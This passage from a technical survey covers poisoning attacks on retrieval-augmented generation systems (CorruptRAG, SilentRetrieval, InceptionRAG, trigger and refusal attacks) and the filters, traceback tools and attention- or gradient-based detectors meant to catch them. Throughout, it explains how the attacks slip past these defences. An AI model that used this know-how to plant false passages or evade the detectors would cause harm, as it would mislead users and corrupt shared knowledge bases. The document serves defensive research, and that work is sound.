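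averages per document. If the attacker's tokens are in two of the five fragments, nine of the ten combinations contain at least one of them, but only three contain both. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that a single bad fragment averaged with two clean ones does no harm. On that assumption the attacker controls three of ten combinations, too few for a majority. If they joined the fragments as text before embedding them, they would have to treat all nine as poisoned.

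RAGPart and RAGMask both lowered attack success on two datasets with four retrievers. The attacks used optimised tokens, a pasted copy of the question, or paraphrases from a language model trained to write text that attracts the retriever. RAGPart blocked slightly more attacks, while RAGMask did less damage to ordinary retrieval but needed more computation for each question.

These tests suited the methods, though, because Pathmanathan and colleagues chose documents unrelated to the question and then added text to make them retrievable. The retriever returned them only because of that text. The researchers acknowledge that a plain false statement on the right subject, such as "Berlin is the capital of France", is different, and argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can catch it.

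GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability), another method from 2025, uses the retriever's gradients to find the tokens that contribute most to a document's similarity score. It then masks those tokens and has a language model estimate how likely the original tokens were in that position. Tokens chosen by an optimiser are usually very unlikely. The operator needs access to the retriever's internals, but not to those of the answering model. Like perplexity, this test is unlikely to detect a false sentence written in ordinary language.

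### Documents that contradict one another

Some filters compare what the documents claim, because a false statement can otherwise look just like a true one. ReliabilityRAG, by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), builds a graph of the retrieved documents in which each document is a point and a line connects any two that contradict each other. It then looks for the largest group of documents with no lines between them, favouring documents that rank higher in the search results, and the model answers from that group.

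Unlike clustering, this method counts agreement between clean documents in their favour. If two documents name Everest, one names Fuji and two are irrelevant, the largest consistent group is the two Everest documents and the two irrelevant ones. The filter drops the Fuji document because it contradicts the Everest documents. RAGDefender handled this case badly, where only one document is poisoned.

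But a contradiction shows only that at least one of two documents is wrong. In the worked example with three poisoned documents, D contradicts A, B and C, while E contradicts nothing. The largest consistent group is A, B, C and E, so the filter removes D, the only document that names Everest. ReliabilityRAG fails here because it treats a consistent majority as trustworthy. TrustRAG and RAGDefender got the same example right because they treat a tight majority as suspicious, but neither assumption holds in general.

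ReliabilityRAG's preference for higher-ranked documents can help if the ranking reflects trustworthiness. Search companies have worked for decades to push spam down their web results. But in a RAG system that ranks documents only by embedding similarity, a high rank may simply mean that the attacker wrote a good match for the question.

The comparison by Jiao and colleagues fits this analysis. Using GPT-4o and ten retrieved candidates, they found that ReliabilityRAG lowered the attack success rate on HotpotQA from 32% to 16% when the attacker used three poisoned documents. With five, the rate was 46%, higher than the 30% they measured with no defence. Although they were testing a competing method, one that trusts consistent groups is likely to struggle when half of the candidates support the same false answer.

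*RADAR*, which Chen, Lyu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a later filter that also uses information from earlier searches. The filter selects documents by solving a minimum-cut problem, which means dividing a graph into two parts so that the connections cut have the lowest total weight. One point in the graph represents the system's conclusions from earlier searches, and each new search updates them. To change a conclusion, a sudden burst of pages about Fuji would have to outweigh a long record of pages about Everest. But true facts also change suddenly, and giving earlier searches more weight makes the system slower to accept such changes as well as harder to poison. Chen and colleagues say that their method balances resistance to poisoning against speed of updating, but the right balance probably depends on how often the facts in a particular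 corpus change.

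## Tracing a wrong answer to its source documents

Neither a document filter nor RevPRAG removes a false passage from the corpus, so the system can retrieve it again for the next question. In 2025 several teams published methods that trace a suspect answer to the documents responsible, so that the operator can delete them. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, classes these methods as traceback defences.

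Suppose a corpus contains five poisoned passages that name Fuji as the highest mountain, and over a month 1,000 people ask which mountain is the highest. Without a defence, all of them would get the answer "Fuji". With a detector that misses 3% of poisoned answers, about 30 people would still get that answer, and the other 970 would get a warning or no answer. If the operator instead traces the first alarm to the five passages and deletes them, nobody can later get an answer based on them, whether they ask the same question or a related one.

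### RAGForensics: asking a model which documents support the answer

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduces RAGForensics, which it presents as the first tracing system for RAG. When a user reports a wrong answer, for example with a feedback button, RAGForensics starts from that answer and the question that led to it. It needs full access to the corpus, but the retriever and language model can be closed.

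The retriever first fetches the top *k* documents for the question, as it did for the user. A language model, not necessarily the one that gave the answer, then judges each document separately. Given the question, the reported answer and the document, it decides whether the document is meant to produce that answer. The prompt instructs it to use no other knowledge, ignore whether the answer is correct, and reason step by step before giving a yes or no.

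RAGForensics sets aside every document that gets a "yes" and retrieves again, so that lower-ranked documents move up to fill the gaps. It stops once it has cleared *k* documents, because the retriever would then return only cleared ones. With *k* = 5 and six Fuji passages in the corpus, a search might go like this:

| Round | New documents judged | Flagged | Cleared so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
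| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The second round matters because an attacker may have planted more passages than fit in one retrieved set. If the operator deleted only the first four, the other two would take their places.

The judge only has to determine whether a document supports "Fuji", not which mountain is highest. This makes its task easier, but RAGForensics therefore cannot tell a poisoned document from one that contains the same mistake by accident.

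The researchers tested RAGForensics against the two versions of Zou and colleagues' attack and against documents containing injected commands. They collected 50 successful attacks of each kind on each of the three usual datasets, with five poisoned documents per question and GPT-4o-mini as both the answering model and the judge. RAGForensics missed between 0% and 3.2% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 2.7% of the clean ones it examined. It did about as well when the attacker planted up to 40 documents per question.

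A simpler method is to ask the answering model which documents it used. It missed 17% to 33% of the documents from Zou and colleagues' attack, though it found nearly all the injected commands. The researchers also altered the poisoned documents in two ways to mislead the judge. RAGForensics still missed at most 4.7% of them, and its false-positive rate stayed below 5%.

### RAGOrigin: scoring each document's responsibility

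A judge that reads documents can fail when the connection between a document and the answer is less obvious. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, found that RAGForensics missed 36% to 88% of documents designed to make a system refuse to answer. In one case the judge identified the match between the document and the refusal, but cleared the document because it didn't push the model towards any particular answer. The team, which includes everyone who wrote the RAGForensics paper, proposed a second method, RAGOrigin, that measures each document's effect instead of asking a model to judge it.

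RAGOrigin first narrows the search. It ranks the whole corpus by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into batches of *k* documents. Starting from the top, it gives the answering model one batch at a time, and a second model checks whether the new answer matches the reported one. The search stops when half of the batches tested so far have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If the first two batches produce "Fuji" and the next two don't, the search stops after four batches, which gives 20 candidates when *k* = 5. This usually leaves no more than a few dozen documents out of millions.

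Each candidate $u$ then gets three scores:

- its embedding similarity to the question;
- how well it helps a language model predict the words of the question;
- how well it helps the model predict the reported answer.

For an answer of $m$ tokens, $a_1$ to $a_m$, and a question $q$, the third score is the average log-probability

$$G(u) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(a_j \mid u, q, a_1,\dots,a_{j-1}).$$

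The second score has the same form but uses the question's tokens instead of the answer's. These probabilities are often unavailable for closed models, so RAGOrigin computes them with a small open model, by default Llama-3.1-8B. A model with 0.5 billion parameters worked almost as well.

RAGOrigin standardises each score across the candidates, as RevPRAG does with activations, and takes the average of the three. Suppose there are ten candidates: five Fuji passages, a page about Everest and four pages about climbing gear. The standardised scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

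| Document | Similarity to question | Predicts question | Predicts "Fuji" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each Fuji passage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Everest page | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
| Each climbing-gear page | −1.2 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.10 |

Finally, k-means divides the averages into two clusters, and RAGOrigin flags the cluster with the higher scores. Here it would flag the five Fuji passages but not the Everest page or the climbing gear text. No one has to set a threshold or know how many documents the attacker planted.

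The clustering needs some clean documents for comparison, which is another reason to search beyond the top *k*. When Zhang and colleagues limited the candidates to the five retrieved documents, RAGOrigin missed 48% of the poisoned documents from the original attack on Natural Questions. If all five are poisoned, k-means still puts some of them in the lower cluster, which probably explains most of the misses.

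### Range, errors and speed

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on seven datasets and 15 attacks, a much wider range than in the RAGForensics paper. The main tests covered five datasets and nine attacks, with 100 successful attempts for each combination. Five of the attacks aimed at a false answer and four at a refusal. RAGOrigin missed almost none of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean candidates. In the same tests, RAGForensics did well on attacks that aimed at a false answer, missing at most 7% of the poisoned documents, but its false-positive rate reached 13%.

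RAGOrigin's results barely changed when the user's question was a paraphrase of the attacker's, or when the corpus grew to 16.7 million texts. It also remained effective against three attacks adapted to its scoring. General methods for attributing a model's output to parts of its prompt did much worse. One of them, ContextCite, missed 24% to 36% of the poisoned documents on Natural Questions and wrongly flagged similar shares of the clean ones.

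RAGOrigin's near-perfect rates may depend partly on how the researchers made the poisoned texts. Kumar and Sahaym found the target question word for word in all 500 poisoned texts they checked from RAGOrigin's tests and in none of 9,500 clean ones. When a document contains the question, the question's words become very easy to predict, which raises the second score. The paper includes no test with the question removed.

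RAGOrigin took 1.3 to 2.2 seconds to trace one wrong answer, while the RAG system took about 1.3 seconds to answer a question. These times come from a machine with eight data-centre GPUs that processed many candidates in parallel, so a smaller operator should expect longer ones. Paid calls to GPT-4o-mini added at most $0.0004 per case. Zhang and colleagues report similar time and cost for RAGForensics. However, *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports about 9 seconds per question for its own version of RAGForensics with Llama-3.1-8B, and 1.2 seconds for its detector, TRACE. Either speed is acceptable for an investigation that runs only after a wrong answer.

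Methods designed for any long prompt can be slower. *TracLLM* (2025) describes one, tested on sets of 50 retrieved texts. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method takes more than 100 seconds per case, while the attention-based method it introduces takes about 10.

### What happens after deletion

Deleting the documents that RAGForensics identified stopped most of the attacks, but the RAG system often still failed to answer correctly. The table gives the range across the three attacks. The test included only questions on which the attack had succeeded before deletion.

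| Dataset | Attack success after deletion | Correct answers after deletion | Correct answers with an added passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0% | 52–56% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 6–12% | 40–54% | 96–98% |
| MS-MARCO | 0% | 80–84% | 100% |

A few missed documents probably explain the attacks that still succeeded on HotpotQA. The miss rates there correspond to three to eight of the 250 poisoned documents, and the attack worked for three to six of the 50 questions.

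The missing correct answers have a different cause. Deletion can only restore the corpus to its state before the attack, which may not have included a clear answer, or the retriever may not have found it. The paper doesn't report the system's accuracy on the same questions before the attack, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall already existed.

The last column shows the effect of a repair. The operator finds the correct answer, has a language model write a short passage stating it, and adds the passage to the corpus with a marker. The operator also instructs the answering model to prioritize marked passages. The system indexes the passage under the user's question, so the same question is sure to retrieve it. Near-perfect accuracy is unsurprising, since the operator has supplied the answer to the question being tested. Doing this for many questions would take a lot of work, and the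 operator would have to strip the marker from incoming documents to prevent an attacker from using it.

RAGOrigin cut attack success to between 0% and 1% in the main tests. After deletions based on RAGForensics, attacks meant to make the system refuse to answer still succeeded for 55% to 97% of questions. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many answers became correct again in either case. Before the attacks, their system had answered 80% to 94% of the target questions correctly, depending on the dataset.

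Deleting whole documents can also remove true information, especially if an attacker has inserted one false sentence into a long and otherwise accurate page. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) instead traces the answer to a particular stretch of text. The method hides one document at a time and queries the model again to find the document whose absence most weakens the false answer. It then repeats this with sentences and shorter phrases inside that document. Depending on the attack, up to 13% of the characters it marked on Natural Questions, and up to 23% on MS-MARCO, fell outside the poisoned text.

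Cui and Liu's method also keeps a log of the exact text the model received with each question. Without such a log, an investigator has to repeat the search, and the corpus may have changed since the user asked. RAGOrigin still worked well when Zhang and colleagues added ten relevant documents per question after the wrong answer. But if the owner of a web page has since taken it down, only a log would still contain its text.

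### Who raises the alarm

Tracing can start only after a person or an automated check flags an answer as suspicious. In the published tests, the researchers skipped this step. They already knew each attack's target answer, so they could pick out the successful attacks and pass them to the tracing system. The low miss rates therefore apply only to attacks that have already been flagged.

Users can't be relied on to report wrong answers, because they usually ask questions they can't answer themselves. Someone who believes that Fuji is the highest mountain has no reason to press the feedback button. If one misled user in 100 reports the answer, about 100 people will receive it, on average, before the first report arrives. An obscure question that only 20 people ever ask would probably produce no report.

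When documents are poisoned, stronger models may decline to answer more often than they give a false answer. Cui and Liu tested six models against five attacks, and GPT-5-mini declined to answer 88% to 97% of the questions. It gave a false answer that matched a poisoned document for only 3% to 10%. Declining to answer is less harmful than giving a false answer, but it gives users even less reason to suspect poisoning.

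Wang and colleagues list three other ways for an operator to learn of a bad answer: developers' own tests, a fact-checking system, and an automatic detector. RevPRAG could serve as the detector if the operator has access to the model's internals, and it can flag an answer even when the user believes it. But every detector raises false alarms, and with either RAGForensics or RAGOrigin, a false alarm can lead to true documents being deleted. If a detector wrongly flags the correct answer "Everest", RAGForensics looks for documents that support it. RAGOrigin always forms two clusters, so it flags something even when the corpus is clean.

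Both papers propose a check for errors not caused by poisoned documents. With RAGForensics, the operator removes the flagged documents and asks the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, those documents were not the cause. Zhang and colleagues ask the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from its training. This second check identified 97% of the wrong answers they collected from systems without poison.

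The second check would also keep the Everest pages from being wrongly identified as poisoned, because most models can give that answer without retrieval. It doesn't protect documents containing a company's internal facts. If a detector wrongly flags a correct answer about this year's travel budget, the model can't reproduce the figure without retrieval, and RAGOrigin then identifies the accurate document as poisoned. Neither check can distinguish a malicious document from an honest one that is out of date, since both kinds can cause an error that disappears when the operator removes the document.

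An attacker can exploit this by reporting correct answers as wrong, so that the operator deletes the true documents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGOrigin is vulnerable to such false reports and recommend that a human reviewer verify the result. The reviewer would need to check the disputed fact independently, and a record of where each document came from would help. If the Fuji passages all came from one account, the reviewer could look for false passages about other subjects from that account, which tracing a single answer would not find.

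## The range of attacks a detector must cover

Researchers have tested most detectors mainly on one kind of attack, in which several fluent documents give the same false answer to a known question. Attackers have many other options, and the number is growing. Data poisoning was the largest topic in the RAG security literature that Mu and colleagues surveyed, at 28.4%, compared with 14.9% for general defence frameworks. A signal that reveals one kind of attack may be absent from another, so a defender needs to know which signals each kind produces.

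### What varies between attacks

An attack meant to produce a false answer is the easiest to check, because a true document can contradict the answer. Some attackers want the system to refuse to answer. Their documents may make no false claim, and the visible sign is that the system replies "I don't know" to a question that other retrieved documents answer. An attack on opinions, which might make a summary of two products favour one of them, has no single target answer and can consist entirely of true statements. An injected instruction may be unrelated to the question.

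Trigger attacks affect only questions that contain a particular word or phrase, such as a company's name. One document can affect the answers to many questions, but an operator who tests the system with questions that lack the trigger will see only normal answers. *RAGuard* (2026), a layered defence unrelated to Cheng and colleagues' filter of the same name, lists trigger attacks among those it did not test. Its detector may catch a trigger that makes the system's answers unstable, but could miss one that produces the same wrong answer every time.

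The number of poisoned documents also matters, since a single one leaves no cluster for a detector to find. An attacker can instead spread the attack across several documents so that none of them contains the false answer.

Attackers who have a copy of the retriever can tune tokens to it, which often garbles the text. Attackers without a copy usually write fluently and often repeat the question. This repetition is a strong cue in many test sets, but the attack can work without it. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the repeated question from published poisoned passages, the retriever still returned 93% of them, and one filter's miss rate rose from 19% to 76%.

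The table gives tendencies, and a single attack can belong to more than one family.

| Attack family | Signals it tends to leave | Signals it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Several fluent false documents | Similar embeddings; the same claim repeated; conflict with true documents | High perplexity; exact duplicates |
| One fluent false document | Conflict with true documents, if the system retrieves any | A cluster; a repeated claim |
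| Optimised tokens | High or uneven perplexity; odd wording | A false statement, if the text only has to be retrieved |
| Injected instruction | Text addressed to a model | High perplexity; a factual conflict |
| Refusal | Refusals despite useful documents | A false answer to check or trace |
| Trigger | One document retrieved for many questions that share a phrase | Any effect on questions without the phrase |
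| Shifted opinion | A one-sided retrieved set | A false claim; a fixed target answer |
| Effect divided among documents | An answer that changes when the model reads the documents separately | A single document that gives the false answer |

### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, released in May 2025, compares 13 attacks under the same conditions. Seven try to make the system give a false answer, three try to make it refuse to answer, and three try to make it refuse whenever the question contains a trigger. Six of the 13 require access to the retriever's parameters. The researchers used five question-answering datasets and two enlarged versions of each, with 100 target questions per dataset for each type of attack. They excluded questions that the system already answered as the attacker wanted. GPT-4o-mini answered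 each question from five retrieved documents.

Five of the seven defences are familiar: paraphrasing, a perplexity filter, InstructRAG, RobustRAG and TrustRAG. The sixth, AstuteRAG, has the model write down what it already knows and merge this with the retrieved documents before answering. The seventh flags embeddings with an unusually large norm (vector length), because lengthening a document's vector can raise its dot product with the question's vector.

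The table averages the results on Natural Questions over the attacks of each type.

| Defence | False answers: attack success | False answers: correct | Refusals: attack success | Triggered refusals: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 14% | 77% | 45% |
| Paraphrasing | 79% | 12% | 80% | 37% |
| Perplexity filter | 78% | 14% | 79% | 46% |
| Norm filter | 78% | 14% | 78% | 46% |
| AstuteRAG | 52% | 40% | 3% | 3% |
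| InstructRAG | 50% | 45% | 2% | 6% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 43% | 25% | 31% |
| TrustRAG | 4% | 71% | 1% | 1% |

The two defences that only detect, the perplexity and norm filters, made practically no difference. The researchers attribute this to the variety of text in a large corpus, which makes it hard to set a reliable threshold. The norm filter was also at a disadvantage because the benchmark ranks documents by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so an attacker had nothing to gain from a long vector.

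AstuteRAG and InstructRAG stopped nearly all refusals but only about a third of the false answers. Both let the model fall back on its own knowledge, which is evidently enough for it to answer instead of refusing, but often not enough for it to reject a specific false answer.

According to the benchmark, current defences "fail to provide robust protection". TrustRAG blocked almost every attack in the table, but without an attack, its accuracy in most settings was more than 20 percentage points below that of an undefended system. On Natural Questions, the gap was about 11 points for the questions used to test false answers, 24 for refusals and 21 for triggered refusals. TrustRAG's logs showed that its first stage often removed all five documents even when every one was clean, so any correct answer had to come from the model's memory.

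Some attacks look weaker in the benchmark than they would elsewhere. Phantom, a trigger attack, never succeeded with cosine similarity but succeeded for 97% of questions on three datasets with the dot product. The same change raised the success rate of BadRAG, another trigger attack, from 35% to 81% on Natural Questions. The model that writes the poisoned passages also matters. The original attack succeeded for 62% of questions with passages by GPT-4o-mini and 84% with passages by GPT-4.1.

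The benchmark leaves out attacks on opinions because their results depend heavily on the topic. It also omits GARAG, one of the three attacks that Tan and colleagues used for RevPRAG. Its seven defences don't include RevPRAG or any other detector that reads a model's internal signals. RevPRAG's performance against attacks that cause refusals or respond to a trigger is unknown, since none of its three attacks was designed to do either.

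### One document instead of several

Clustering filters and voting defences work best when an attacker needs several documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduces CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one poisoned document per question. The document reads like an update that corrects older sources, and many honest documents read the same way.

CorruptRAG succeeded for 84% to 98% of questions across three datasets and four GPT models, with one poisoned document per question and five documents retrieved. The original attack succeeded for 48% to 83% when limited to one document. Using a single document used to lower an attack's success rate considerably, and CorruptRAG avoids most of that loss. The attacker must know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system. The simpler of CorruptRAG's two versions also has a narrow effect,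 because related questions may still get correct answers.

One detector asks a language model whether a text is malicious. It flagged 95% of injected instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's documents. In the CorruptRAG test it also flagged 20% of the clean cases, so it did worse than guessing there.

Extra true documents helped less against CorruptRAG than against the original attack. On Natural Questions, they cut the original attack's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80% in one version and from 95% to 81% in the other. In the benchmark's enlarged corpora, with 30 correct documents added per question, the original attack succeeded for 3% of questions and the more fluent version of CorruptRAG for 20%.

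TrustRAG seems to handle CorruptRAG well in the benchmark, where it held the attack to 3% or 4% on Natural Questions. But the benchmark evidently inserted several CorruptRAG documents for each question. It reports retrieval with the F1 score, which combines precision (the poisoned share of the retrieved set) and recall (the share of the inserted poison that the system retrieved). If an attacker inserts one document and the system retrieves it among five, the highest possible score is

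$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 1}{0.2 + 1} \approx 0.33.$$

The benchmark gives 0.86 and 0.95 for the two versions, so its result doesn't show how TrustRAG would handle CorruptRAG as designed. TrustRAG had to rely on its second stage against a single document from another attack.

A contradiction filter still has a signal to detect, because CorruptRAG's document explicitly contradicts the true ones. But the filter needs true documents in the retrieved set, and these are often scarce on Natural Questions.

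### Tuned text that still reads well

Perplexity filters can catch text that an attacker has tuned to the retriever if the tuning garbles it. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) presents an attack that tunes documents while keeping them fluent. On Natural Questions, these documents had an average perplexity of 32.4, close to the 28.4 of clean passages. The table shows the share of documents that four detectors flagged for this attack, for a 2023 attack by Zhong and colleagues that uses optimised tokens, and for Qian's own version of the original attack.

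| Detector | Optimised tokens (2023) | Original attack | SilentRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2% | 78.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 as a filter | 89.3% | 71.4% | 14.2% |
| Simplified RAGuard-style filter | 67.8% | 52.3% | 34.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.4% | 58.9% | 31.6% |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from the bulk of the clean ones, allowing for how widely they spread in each direction.

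The perplexity filter flagged SilentRetrieval's documents hardly more often than clean ones, since about 5% of clean Natural Questions passages also have a perplexity above 50. The drop for the RAGuard-style filter is less surprising, because Qian trained it on documents from the 2023 attack. The middle column shows Qian's version of the original attack, which had an average perplexity of 413. It is not the fluent version, which earlier tests found hard to detect by perplexity.

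People did not do much better than the automated filters. Ten annotators rated 150 documents of each kind. When their ratings were combined, they flagged 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's documents and 7.3% of clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They flagged 83.3% of the documents with optimised tokens.

SilentRetrieval requires more from the attacker than CorruptRAG does, namely access to a retriever's parameters and about 15 minutes of computation per document. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded for 57.5% of questions with one document and 69.2% with three. The average success rate fell to 39.3% when the target system used a different retriever from the one the attacker had tuned for. In a test with 21 million passages, the success rate was 41.5%.

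Defences that don't try to identify the poisoned document worked better than the four detectors. Qian combined keyword search, a reranker and a vote among answers from separate documents. This reduced the attack's success rate to 25.6%, but the system took six times as long to answer. Using ten documents in the vote instead of five lowered the rate to 21.3% but made the system 11 times slower.

### Harmless-looking passages that work together

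Many filters judge each document separately, which assumes that a harmful document is harmful on its own. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that breaks this assumption by dividing its effect between two passages. Neither passage states the false answer, but a model that reads both can infer it.

The attack succeeded for 83% to 90% of questions across the three usual datasets when two of the ten retrieved passages were poisoned and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered. The original attack, also with two poisoned passages, succeeded for 32% to 76%. Both attacks were then tested against five defences.

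| Defence | Original attack: success | InceptionRAG: success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32–76% | 83–90% |
| Attention filter | 17–49% | 60–75% |
| ReliabilityRAG's contradiction filter | 20–65% | 57–79% |
| RAGForensics, used as a filter | 8–13% | 48–54% |
| FilterRAG | 3–37% | 15–57% |
| RAGDefender | 1–13% | 24–42% |

RAGForensics uses a judge to check whether a given document is meant to produce the wrong answer, and for each of these passages the correct judgment may be no. FilterRAG, which looks for an unusual concentration of the question's words, did well on HotpotQA but poorly on MS-MARCO.

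RAGDefender did best on two of the three datasets and on average, probably because it compares documents with one another. The two passages are also less innocuous than the description suggests. In the printed examples, both contain the question word for word, which should make their embeddings similar, and both include phrases that tell the system how to treat the passage. Without these phrases, the attack's success rate with the same model fell to between 40% and 66%. None of the five defences looks specifically for instructions, but a prompt-injection detector might catch these phrases.

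More capable models offered no protection. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded for 46% of questions with Llama-2-7B and 88% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is presumably better at connecting the two passages. Having the model read each document separately and vote on the answer lowered the success rate. But, as with RobustRAG, it also reduced accuracy on questions that need several documents, with a marked drop on HotpotQA. A detector for this family of attacks has to distinguish a planted chain of reasoning from a legitimate one.

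The attacker also has to query the target system many times while preparing the passages. Zhang and colleagues report about 42 calls per target question, but this average spreads 4,000 preparatory calls over 100 targets. An attacker with only one target question would still need all 4,000 calls to prepare the attack in the same way. An operator could look for such bursts of queries in the logs, even if the passages themselves look harmless.

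## Detectors that read attention, gradients and hidden states

An attacker can write poisoned passages that look ordinary, but those passages still have to change the model's answer. Since 2025, several detectors have looked for signs of that influence inside a language model. The earlier RevPRAG also looks for such signs, but it classifies one pattern of activations per answer, which mixes the effects of all the documents. The newer detectors measure the influence of each document or of single words, so they can often identify the poisoned text as well as detect the attack.

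### Attention to each document

Attention weights indicate roughly how much a model draws on each earlier token, so adding up the weights on a document's tokens gives that document's share of the attention. If one false passage causes the model to answer "Fuji" despite several true passages, its share should be unusually large.

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, built a document filter on this idea, called AV Filter. It expresses each document's share as a percentage and computes the variance of the shares. Suppose one of ten documents gets 28% of the attention and the other nine get 8% each. The average is 10%, so the variance is

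$$\frac{18^2 + 9 \times 2^2}{10} = 36.$$

If the variance is above the filter's threshold of 26.2, the filter removes the document with the largest share and computes the variance again. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed as many documents as the operator thinks an attacker could have planted.

When Mistral-7B answered RealtimeQA questions with one of ten documents poisoned, the filter cut the original attack's success rate from 23% to 9% and raised accuracy from 50% to 57%. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy from 72% to 64%. Kumar and Sahaym note that the filter's published false-positive rates range from 5% to 45%. Choudhary and colleagues deliberately accepted false alarms, reasoning that losing a few clean documents does little harm when most of the others are clean. They assume that at least two clean documents support the right answer. If only one does,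 that document may receive enough attention for the filter to remove it.

D-SCAN, the detector that Ren and colleagues compared with RevPRAG, flags whole cases instead of removing documents. For a document $D_k$ of $L_k$ tokens, it computes the attention density

$$A_k = \frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{t}\sum_{j \in D_k}\alpha_{t,j},$$

where $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the attention from answer token $t$ to document token $j$. Dividing each density by the total gives a weight $w_k$ for each document, and the entropy of these weights measures how evenly the model spreads its attention:

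$$H = -\sum_k w_k \log w_k.$$

The weights below are invented.

| Retrieved set | Weights of the five documents | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five clean documents, all useful | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Two Fuji passages and three clean documents | 0.35, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.43 |
| One Everest page and four irrelevant documents | 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.23 |

Ren and colleagues found lower entropy in poisoned cases than in clean ones and named the effect "attention collapse". But the last row, which contains no poison, has the lowest entropy of the three. Their three datasets consist of questions that need facts from several documents, so a model answering from clean documents would likely spread its attention across them. Low entropy may be normal for a simple question that only one document answers, but they did not test such questions.

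They also found that the model was more confident when poisoned. It gave its own words higher probabilities, and its answers varied less across ten attempts at the same question. A detector that looks for low-confidence answers would therefore miss this kind of poison.

D-SCAN measures the entropy, variance and density of attention over both documents and tokens, and feeds these measurements into a linear classifier. The table compares its AUROC with those of two reduced versions and two alternatives. ReDeEP is a hallucination detector that reads a model's internals.

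| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | 0.934 | 0.833 | 0.906 |
| D-SCAN, one answer per question | 0.874 | 0.801 | 0.881 |
| D-SCAN without document measures | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.860 |
| D-SCAN without token measures | 0.862 | 0.746 | 0.867 |
| ReDeEP | 0.840 | 0.795 | 0.767 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, asked to spot the poison | 0.854 | 0.788 | 0.850 |

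D-SCAN's best results require ten answers to every question, which few operators would pay for. With one answer, it is only one to three points ahead of asking a small language model directly. Asking a model directly is unreliable, however, since two of the other three models that Ren and colleagues tried did little better than chance. They conclude that the document measures provide most of the signal. The 2Wiki results clearly support this, but on HotpotQA performance fell more when they removed the token measures than when they removed the document measures.

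Ren and colleagues also report that D-SCAN detects poison well even when the model resists it and answers correctly, though it does better on attacks that succeed. This would fill the gap that RevPRAG leaves by ignoring failed attacks. Their explanation is that poison draws attention even when it fails to change the answer. Document length may be a simpler explanation, because the poisoned documents in their test were longer than the clean ones, as Kumar and Sahaym found, and that difference is there whether or not the attack works.

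The paper gives no false-positive rate at a working threshold, so an operator can't tell how many false alarms to expect. It also suggests using the attention weights to locate the poisoned document, but doesn't measure how often this method finds the right one.

### TRACE: finding the word that drives the answer

Chen and colleagues designed TRACE to find the attacker's target answer before the model gives it. TRACE looks for a word that strongly influences the model and recurs across the retrieved documents.

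TRACE measures influence with gradients. A gradient indicates how much the model's output would change if one nudged each number in a token's embedding slightly. For a token with embedding $x_i$ in a text of $n$ tokens, the influence on a phrase $y$ is

$$I(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \right\rVert_2,$$

the length of the gradient of the phrase's log-probability. If embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient for "Fuji" were (3, 4), its influence would be $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. A word with the gradient (1, 0) would have an influence of 1.

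In the first phase, $y$ is the fixed phrase "Yes, the answer is:". TRACE finds the five most influential tokens in each document, ignoring punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps the phrases that occur in enough documents. In the second phase, TRACE replaces $y$ with each remaining phrase and checks whether the phrase's own words are among the three most influential tokens in enough documents. If they are, it raises an alarm.

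Suppose four of the five documents about the highest mountain are poisoned. At the balanced setting, a phrase must occur in four documents to pass the first phase and be influential in three to pass the second.

| Document | Some influential words in phase 1 | Is "Fuji" in the top three in phase 2? |
|---|---|---|
| A (poisoned) | Fuji, Honshu | Yes |
| B (poisoned) | Fuji, summit | Yes |
| C (poisoned) | Fuji, Japan | No |
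| D (poisoned) | Fuji, Honshu | Yes |
| E (clean) | Everest, Nepal | No |

If "Fuji" occurs in four documents and the other words in fewer, only "Fuji" passes the first phase. In the second phase, it is influential in three documents, so TRACE raises an alarm and reports "Fuji" as the suspected target.

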